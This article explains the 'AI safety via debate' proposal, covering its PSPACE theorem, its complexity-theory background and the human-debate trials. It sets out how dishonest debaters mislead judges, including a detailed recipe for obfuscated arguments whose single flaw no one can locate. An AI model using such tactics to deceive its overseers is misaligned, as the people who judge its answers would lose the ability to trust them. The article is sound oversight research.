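# AI safety via debate: the PSPACE theorem of 2018 and what experiments have tested

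## The debate game and the complexity classes it is compared with

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a judge, and the one the judge believes wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate* and proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions that, as far as anyone knows, are far beyond what the judge could settle alone. The theorem belongs to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

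### Supervising answers that people cannot check

Developers often train AI systems on human judgement. People say which of a system's two attempts at a task was better, and training adjusts the system towards the attempts they preferred. They only need to recognise success, even if they couldn't do the task themselves. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Anyone can see whether the robot landed it, though hardly anyone could work the controls well enough to produce one.

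Problems arise when people cannot recognise success either. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI post announcing the paper, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving mention an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots and whose behaviour may be too complex for a person to assess. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell list several reasons why human answers go wrong. People have biases. They also lack knowledge; deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may require knowing both medicine and law. And some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thinking than a person can do. A system trained on such answers can produce plausible falsehoods without any intent to deceive, because its training gives it no standard of truth other than human approval.

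Researchers call the search for a way around this problem *scalable oversight*. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael of New York University describes it as the question of how to supervise a system on a task you cannot do yourself. In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer. The person then has to follow a dispute, which may be much easier than finding the answer, just as jurors with no medical training can follow two expert witnesses.

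### The game, step by step

The 2018 version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

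The judge follows an instruction in plain language, for instance to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at first the judge would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice expects no further reply to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins. The judge does not end the debate as soon as they feel sure, because a judge who stopped after Alice's remark about the passport would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

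Alice may not change her answer during the debate. If she had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. This rule would be odd in a conversation between people, who hope to learn from each other, but it keeps debates short. A full case for Bali would cover beaches, prices, jet lag, the weather in each month, and every objection to each of these points. These arguments form a tree with an enormous number of branches, and a debate follows only one path through it. The judge can learn about the whole tree from this path only if strong debaters chose it. If Alice is a strong debater, she raised the passport problem because it was her most promising objection, so its failure suggests that her others would have failed too.

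Debate is a training method, so once training ends, a user can take the system's answer from step 2 and skip the rest of the debate. The hope is that a system that has learned to expect an opponent will give answers it could defend against one, but this depends on how well training carries over to use. In OpenAI's post, Amodei and Irving say that debate does not address distributional shift, the errors a system makes in situations unlike those it was trained on, and that other techniques have to deal with it. To save human time, a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most training debates. "Judge" therefore covers people, models and, in the theorem, a plain algorithm.

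Unlike a defence lawyer, who must argue for the defendant, each debater in this game chooses its own answer, and both can choose the true one. Neither is rewarded simply for defending a falsehood.

### Zero-sum games, optimal play and equilibrium

Debate is a *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues argue against rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that could decide the reward in advance, and two debaters with a common interest could agree on lies that fit together. The method needs each debater to gain from exposing the other's lies.

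*Optimal play* means that each debater always makes the best move against the strongest possible opponent. In noughts and crosses, two such players always draw. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When players take turns and nothing is hidden, a pair of optimal strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, so the two ideas are nearly the same for the basic debate game.

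Irving and colleagues still prefer to speak of equilibria, for two reasons. First, they consider versions in which both debaters speak at once, and such games may have no single best move (in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random). Second, a model of limited size cannot work out everything that follows from the current position, so a game with no hidden information can behave like one that has it.

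In an *honest equilibrium*, the debaters give true answers because lying loses. Whether debate has one depends on the judge and on how well lies hold up against rebuttals. If the judge always voted for the longer speech, for example, the equilibria would consist of long speeches, whether or not they were true.

### The central claim and three hopes

The whole proposal rests on one claim, which Irving and colleagues state in a sentence: in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. If it does hold, a debater who lies should expect to lose to an equally able opponent, and the safest opening is the truth. They then hope for three more things:

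- **Honest equilibria.** In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details that the other missed. The word "every" makes this a strong hope, since one honest equilibrium among several dishonest ones would not satisfy it.
- **Training that finds them.** Gradient descent, the standard procedure that improves a model by many small adjustments, can reach approximate equilibria through *self-play*, in which a model plays against itself or its own earlier versions, and training stays stable once it is near them. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs by 2018, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that says it must converge.
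- **No loss of ability.** At equilibrium the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures. If debate made systems noticeably weaker or much more expensive to train, developers would have a reason to use something less safe.

The central claim is about difficulty, but the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Nothing is difficult for such debaters, so all that matters is whether a refutation exists. With real systems, it also matters whether a debater can find it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the central claim, even though it seems to support it.

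### P, NP, the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false" in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The usual contrast is with exponential time. For a question 60 symbols long, a method whose step count is the square of the length needs 3,600 steps. A method that doubles its work with every symbol needs 2⁶⁰ steps, which is more than the age of the universe in seconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as the standard, though rough, mark of a problem that computers can feasibly solve.

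The classes below contain yes-or-no questions, and travel supplies an example of each.

**P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. For example, checking whether a finished itinerary stays within a distance budget takes one addition per leg.

**NP** contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a round trip can visit every city on a list once and stay within a distance limit. The number of possible tours grows very quickly with the number of cities, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one within the limit. But checking a proposed tour is the easy task from the previous paragraph.

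The **polynomial hierarchy** extends this pattern by adding an opponent. Suppose the question is whether some trip through Bali is at least as good as every other trip. A "yes" no longer has an obvious short proof, because someone shown a fine trip through Bali cannot tell whether a better one exists elsewhere. With two debaters, Alice names her trip through Bali, Bob names the best rival he can find, and the judge only has to compare the two. Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, ..." make up the level written Σ₂P. Each further level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every", which corresponds to one more turn in the debate.

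**PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example comes from a children's game in which players take turns naming cities. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, nobody may repeat a city, and the first player who is stuck loses. The question is whether the player who starts can force a win, given the list of allowed cities. A computer can answer it by playing one sequence of moves to its end, noting who won, backing up a move and trying the next option. It has to store only the current sequence, which is never longer than the list, although the number of sequences may be exponential. In terms of the hierarchy, the number of alternations may grow with the length of the question instead of being fixed.

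Irving and colleagues match these classes with training methods. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Class | Form of the question | Who speaks to the judge | Matching training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | H(q) | nobody; the judge answers alone | supervised learning: a model imitates answers that people supply |
| NP | ∃x H(q, x) | one system offers x | reinforcement learning: a model earns reward when the judge approves its output |
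| Σ₂P | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Alice offers x, Bob replies with y | games of two rounds |
| PSPACE | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | Alice and Bob alternate, for longer when the question is longer | games with a variable number of rounds |

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for the whole class. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is both hard for the class and in it. The round-trip problem is NP-complete. The city game becomes PSPACE-complete when an arbitrary rule, rather than the alphabet, determines which city may follow which. Complete problems are the most difficult in their class, and a result about one of them carries over to the rest.

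Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most theorists believe that the classes all differ, but nobody has proved that any of them is strictly larger than the one before. The theorem is interesting only if P and PSPACE differ, since otherwise the judge could answer every PSPACE question without hearing a debate. Irving and colleagues describe the comparison as only an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from it that, in principle, the judge's limits need not cap what a supervised system can learn to do.

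### From the theorem to real debates

In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so it was hard to test a method meant for systems stronger than their judges. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. An *information gap* means that the debaters see material, such as a text, that the judge can't. The debaters can show the judge small pieces of it but must not be able to fake them, because a debate about how a coin landed isn't useful if the coin stays hidden. It is still an open question whether knowing more is a good substitute for thinking better. Irving told Quanta Magazine that researchers still have to ask in what way the debaters know more, and that for reasoning tasks the answer may not be access to a text.

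The usual comparison for debate is *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues to the judge with no opponent.

Moving from the theorem to a working method involves three assumptions. The first is optimal play. Real debaters only approximate it, and Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters are honest too, though they concede that this hope "is far from a solid argument". The second is that the game has an equilibrium in which honesty wins, which is the central claim in game-theoretic terms. The third is a reliable judge. The judge in the theorem has limited computing power but never makes a mistake within those limits, whereas people do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate would correct a judge's biases and below which it would amplify them. Below the threshold, the debater who played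 best might be the one who misled the judge most skilfully.

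## How optimal play answers a PSPACE question, and what the proof assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, solves L. A "problem" here is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the starting player can force a win in the city game, for every possible list of cities. Alice must always argue for "yes" and Bob for "no". Optimal play "solves" L if Alice wins whenever the answer is yes and Bob wins whenever it is no.

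### Adding one turn at a time

Suppose first that only Alice speaks. She makes one statement, x, about the question q, and she wins if the judge H returns "true". A perfect Alice finds a winning x whenever one exists, so she wins exactly when ∃x H(q, x) is true.

Next, Bob replies with a statement y, and he wins if H returns "false". A perfect Bob will find any reply that defeats Alice's x, so she needs an x that wins against every reply. She wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) is true. If she then speaks again, she can choose her statement z after hearing y, and the condition becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z). Each of Alice's turns adds a "there is" and each of Bob's adds a "for every", so if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the number of quantifiers can too.

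The proof also requires that every PSPACE problem can take this form. For this step, Irving and colleagues rely on Michael Sipser's textbook, which repeatedly halves the calculation. Suppose a computer settles the question using m bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program. It has at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it hasn't finished after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Alice claims that it reaches "yes" within 2ᵐ steps. She states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half he disputes. Alice then does the same for the midpoint of that half, and they continue until, after m rounds, they disagree about a single step. The judge checks whether the second state follows from the first.

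If the computer does answer yes, Alice can report the true memory contents at each midpoint, so Bob never finds a false half. If it doesn't, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives. The calculation may run for exponentially many steps, but the debate has about 2m turns and no statement is much longer than m bits.

A computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win any such debate, just as it can for the city game. Debate with a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

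### Playing out a small formula

Take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)

where each letter is either true or false. Alice sets x, Bob sets y, Alice sets z, and the judge evaluates the three brackets. Alice wins if all three are true.

The last two brackets are both true exactly when z equals y. Alice sets z after Bob has set y, so she can always copy him. The first bracket is false only if x and y are both false.

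| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | Alice's best z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | all brackets true; Alice wins |
| true | false | false | all brackets true; Alice wins |
| false | true | true | all brackets true; Alice wins |
| false | false | either | first bracket false; Bob wins |

Alice should open with "true", after which Bob has no winning reply, so the formula is true.

The judge sees only one row of this table. Suppose the play goes true, false, false. The judge checks three brackets, finds that they hold, and declares the formula true, even though its truth also depends on what would have happened if Bob had set y to true. The judge can ignore that possibility only because a perfect Bob would have set y to true if that had been better for him.

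The order of the turns also matters. If Alice had to set z before Bob set y, he could always win by choosing the opposite value. A formula with 60 variables has 2⁶⁰ possible assignments, but the debate would take only 60 turns.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Checking whether a number is prime takes polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers with up to n bits.

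Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that count the same way.

| Halving | Claim in dispute | How Alice divides it | Bob points to | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 | 2 |
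| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 2 from 8 to 11, 1 from 12 to 15 | 8 to 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 8 to 11 | 1 from 8 to 9, 1 from 10 to 11 | 8 to 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 8 to 9 | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 9 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

She could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but it wouldn't have helped. The judge checks that her two counts add up to the total in dispute, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false. She could have won only by opening with the true count, 6. If she had then divided it truthfully, Bob could only have disputed true counts, ending with a true claim about one number.

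Narrowing 2ⁿ numbers down to one takes n halvings. For 2⁶⁰ numbers, the judge does about 60 small sums and one primality test. The best direct counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or roughly a billion for n = 60.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to check a simulation, such as a physics model that runs for exponentially many steps. This works only if the simulation has no randomness. If each step includes some noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob has no single bad step to point to. Including the random numbers in the question would make the simulation deterministic and the theorem apply again, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play that version, and they leave the problem open.

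### In PSPACE, but not every PSPACE-hard problem

The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, up to and including the PSPACE-complete ones. People sometimes summarise it by saying that debate can solve PSPACE-hard problems, but this is too broad, because PSPACE-hardness sets a lower limit on a problem's difficulty and no upper one. For example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is PSPACE-hard, but no computer can solve it. No debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve it either, since a computer could then solve it by playing out all the possible debates.

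This is also why Irving and colleagues list perfect play in "turn limited" Go as an example. Professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, but the paper cites artificial games constructed to last more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

"AI safety via debate" aims to let a debater win by showing that a question needs a longer debate than the rules allow. For example, Alice might claim that a game will go on too long for a 100-move debate to settle. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that her claim was false.

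### Older results on alternation and debate

Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of a 1981 result by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. Their paper, *Alternation*, studied an imaginary computer that can branch into several continuations at once. At an "existential" branch it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" branch only if all of them do. They proved that this machine can do in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can do with polynomial memory. An existential branch is the same as one of Alice's turns, and a universal branch is the same as one of Bob's. Irving and colleagues added the interpretation, in which the debaters are AI systems in training and the judge supplies the training signal.

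Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had already studied debates with a judge in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). Two players take turns writing on a tape, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", and a polynomial-time judge decides who is right. They compared the judge to a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites of an election debate. They proved that a judge who flips a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. This judge never errs when the answer is yes and the "yes" player plays correctly, but has some chance of error when the answer is no, which repeated checks can reduce.

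So that the judge can check the debate without reading all of it, the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over a long string. At the end, the "yes" player adds a proof that a judge who read everything would have agreed, and the actual judge spot-checks that proof. A person couldn't follow such a transcript as an argument. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later shortened these debates to a length only slightly more than proportional to the size of the circuit that defines the ordinary debate.

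### How much of the debate the judge has to read

Theorem 1 lets the judge read the whole transcript, which could be very long. Irving and colleagues imagined a person who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. They pointed out that the theorem still holds for such a judge, but suspected that people limited in this way would make more mistakes.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the fewest bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that a judge can read while the debater on the true side can still force a win.

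Their method adds a stage to an ordinary debate:

1. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
2. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have done on the full transcript. She gives the value of every gate, which is an elementary operation that combines two bits into one.
3. If she is wrong about the result, at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob writes down the number of that gate.
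4. The judge reads Bob's number, then the gate's value and its two inputs, and checks this one operation.

If the judge's calculation has s gates, Bob's number takes log₂ s bits and the check takes three more, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a calculation with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The judge must also read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one in light of those already read, could look at fewer than 2ᵏ different places, and these must include all n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a question with a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but 20 is the lower limit. The number their method guarantees depends on the size of the judge's calculation, and for a trillion gates it is 43.

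They conclude that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer one fixed advice string of polynomial length for each question length. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read hardly helps, since a judge who can err up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. These results are consistent with the constant number of bits in Condon and colleagues' result, which counts only bits read from the debate and not those read from the question.

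It may be very hard to show that any particular problem needs much more than the lower limit. Proving that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

The number of bits the judge reads doesn't measure human effort, though. The judge can read less because Alice writes out the judge's entire calculation, which makes the transcript longer. She also has to know what that calculation is, and nobody can write out a person's judgement as a list of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which the judge is a large language model, or another system whose workings the debaters can't see. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theorem suggests.

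### What the proof assumes

The proof of Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power. To open the debate about 2⁶⁰ numbers, Alice must already know how many primes there are, and Bob must be able to tell which half of her count is false. Later theorems limit the work that the honest debater has to do; *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, for example, does so on the assumption that the calculation breaks down into steps a person can judge.
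- They play perfectly. In the prime-counting debate, Bob loses if he points to a true half even once. Suppose Alice always hides her lie in only one half and Bob identifies it 99% of the time. Over 20 halvings, enough for about a million numbers, he would catch her 82% of the time. Over 60 halvings he would catch her only 55% of the time.
- The judge never makes a mistake, and the judge's rule fits the problem. The theorem starts from a problem and then provides a judge for it. It does not work for every polynomial-time judge.

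The truth wins because of the last assumption. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate thinks the primes are exactly the odd numbers above 1. There are seven such numbers below 16: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. With this judge, Alice wins by claiming 7, however well Bob plays, and would lose by giving the true answer, 6. Even with perfect play, the debate now determines how many numbers the judge believes to be prime.

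In Theorem 1, honesty wins because the judge was designed to make it win. Human judges are not designed this way, and the same person, with the same habits and gaps in knowledge, has to judge debates about medicine, law and transit systems. Optimal play then leads to whatever answers that person can be persuaded to accept, so whether the answers are true depends on the person.

A single judge who can evaluate formulas is enough for all of PSPACE. Deciding whether a formula like the one with x, y and z is true is itself a PSPACE-complete problem, so any question in PSPACE can be turned into such a formula. But somebody has to write the formula, which is possible only if a precise calculation defines the correct answer, and nobody has such a calculation for where to go on vacation. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold when AI systems rely on powerful but informal reasoning,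 or when people can't formalise the standards they judge by. They also point out that zooming in on one part of a summary works perfectly if the parts combine by something as simple as addition, as the prime counts do. It is less clear that this works when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other.

The proof uses H only by giving it statements and reading its verdict, so it would still work if H consulted a person. Complexity theorists have also proved that a single untrusted system, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge who flips coins of the answer to any PSPACE question. But that proof turns the judge's rule into equations and tests them at random points, which nobody knows how to do with a person's judgement. This is a theoretical reason for using two debaters instead of one.

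The theorem also guarantees only that the verdict is correct under optimal play. If the true answer is no, Alice will lose whatever she says, so optimal play gives her no reason to prefer true statements to false ones. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth throughout a debate.

### What is left without optimal play

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a July 2020 post by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, extended the comparison with complexity classes to other proposals for supervising AI systems. It treats the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimally trained model gives the right answer, even if the human can't check it. The table follows the revised list in his follow-up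 post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Class | What it contains | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | questions a computer can settle in polynomial time | imitation learning |
| PSPACE | questions it can settle with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | questions it can settle in exponential time | amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | questions for which it can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time | debate with cross-examination |
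| R | questions it can settle at all | amplification and market making with pointers |

In amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the results. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate an AI system with help from other AI systems trained in the same way. Market making uses one model to predict what a person will conclude and another to find information that changes the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question its opponent, which must answer each question without seeing its other answers. Pointers are short references to texts too long for the person to read.

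The entries in this table are lower bounds that assume the model is already optimal, so debate's low position doesn't make it the weaker method in practice. Amplification, for instance, reaches EXP because the person can ask the model what a calculation looks like at step i, and the model's answer depends on its answer about step i − 1. Each question is short, but the chain of answers can be exponentially long, and all of them have to be right. Irving and colleagues noted that debate has an advantage when the number of steps is small. It can find the best vacation destination in two turns, while amplification needs more levels of subquestions as the list of places grows.

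Hubinger also writes that without optimal play, debate covers only the problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can check, which limits it to NP rather than PSPACE. He attributes the point to Irving and colleagues, whose abstract makes the related remark that direct judging answers only NP questions. The small formula shows why optimal play matters. If the judge can't assume that Bob chose his best reply, a play that ends in Alice's favour establishes only that one combination of x, y and z makes the brackets true. The judge still doesn't know what would have happened if Bob had replied differently.

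A commenter on Hubinger's post used this to argue against relying on such theorems. The commenter reasoned that physical computers can't solve problems outside P, while debate and similar proposals would solve them if training reached its optimum. Training therefore can't reach the optimum, and arguments about how safe the optimum is don't establish that the systems people build are safe. Another commenter replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve a small example of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. On this view the idealised result is still worth having, just as it is reassuring to know that a training algorithm would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power.

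The reply weakens the first step of the argument, because a real system might play a small debate perfectly. But the reply doesn't support the inference for large debates. If the debaters don't play optimally, Theorem 1 doesn't limit how far the verdicts can be from the truth, so a case for trusting them needs some other argument.

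## Debaters with limited computing power: flaws nobody can find, and the later theorems

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. Irving and colleagues proved Theorem 1 for debaters with unlimited computing power, and the honest side may need that power. To find the false half of a calculation with 2⁶⁰ steps, Bob might have to redo the calculation, which no trained model could do. Limiting both debaters equally doesn't solve the problem, because making a false argument can take much less computation than finding the mistake in it.

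Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below X and that there is no factor above X, choosing X so that the two are about equally plausible. Bob knows that one part is false, but he can't tell which. If he could do so at every split, he could factor the number. Bob has a proof that the quick test works, but Alice can make the same complaint about it, that one of its steps must be wrong although she can't tell which.

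Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since Bob could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worried about it because people arguing about physics had found less obvious ways to do the same thing.

### Trials with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe work that a team at OpenAI did in the second half of 2019. Human debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, the other argued for a clearly worse one, and a judge with less expertise had to pick between them. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a big air bubble in it melts.

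The team first planned a conventional experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would read debate transcripts. The team would compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The team gave this up, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates also failed with much better judges, including smart, motivated people who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. Instead of a statistical comparison, the team then set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. Whenever a debate went wrong, the team would work out why and change the rules.

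In many of the early failures, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team responded by making each debater state a few short claims, one of which became the subject of the next round, so that the debate ended on something narrow. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, "displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together, and a debater could switch between the two depending on which step was attacked. Cross-examination helped because a debater could ask an earlier copy of the opponent which meaning it intended, and that copy didn't know which one would be convenient later. Human debaters can't be copied, so the rules had them go back and replay the debate if an answer came as a surprise.

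None of these rules solved a problem that Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that it would squirt further from one of them. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

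In the December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was a general problem. They had changed how they chose judges, who now had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. The debaters were researchers and contractors. Dishonest debaters could often produce an *obfuscated argument*, one with a fatal flaw that neither side could feasibly locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no reliable way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

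The team doesn't give win rates. The claim that the two kinds of argument look alike rests on the team's own reading of them. When a commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes answered that it had not done so systematically. The trials are good evidence that a motivated person can use this tactic, but they don't show how often it would beat a well-prepared opponent. Barnes also thought people might not be naturally good at the tactic and AI systems might be better.

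### How to hide a flaw from yourself

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, Alice starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends each of those two points in the same way. She never needs to know which of her sub-claims are false.

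Logic provides an exact example. Suppose F is false and Alice has to defend it. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims "A is true" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend "A is true", she picks another unsettled statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if B implies A, then A". She defends her other claim the same way, using a statement C. She now has four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which only one is false.

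Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw that neither side can locate. If Bob challenges a random step, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Repeatedly narrowing the argument to one half would lead a perfect debater to the flaw in ten rounds, but Bob would have to guess the correct half ten times in a row, which also has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The judge learns little from a step that turns out to be fine. A judge who initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be flawed should now think it 49.97% likely.

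The judge still has to decide what to do when Bob can't point to a flaw. If the judge accepts the argument, Alice wins with a false argument 999 times out of 1,000. If the judge rejects it, an honest debater with a sound 1,000-step argument will lose to any opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere.

The situation is much better when an argument can fail only through many flaws at once:

| Flawed steps needed to sink a 1,000-step argument | Chance that one random challenge finds a flaw | Separate random challenges for a 95% chance |
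|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 10% | 29 |
| 250 | 25% | 11 |

A judge who could handle thousands of challenges wouldn't need a debate. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. They concluded that debate is trustworthy only for arguments small enough to check this way or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. In complexity terms, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate drops from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify with the help of coin flips.

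The honest debater may be unable to win by explaining how they know the answer. An expert's confidence often comes from having seen many similar cases, and the expert may not be able to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described finding a version of debate that avoids obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

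### Doubly-efficient debate: write the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time and leaves the dishonest one unlimited. The honest side still wins, and a person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her argument, and each step is small enough for a person to judge. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step case, Bob checks all 1,000 steps, finds the flaw and wins every time.

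The theorem therefore replaces unlimited computing power with two other assumptions. The argument must be short enough to write out in full, in steps that people could check if they had the time. The debaters must also be able to predict accurately what a person would say about any step, since Bob can't ask someone about all 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry that this second assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do.

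The theorem covers every question that a computer could settle in polynomial time with access to human judgement, and questions for which a debater can propose an answer with a complete argument that people could verify. This falls far short of PSPACE. In the RSA example, Alice's claims eventually reduce to claims about single possible factors, which are far too numerous to write down.

Human judgements also vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for judges who answer at random with fixed probabilities. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 3/4 of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4.

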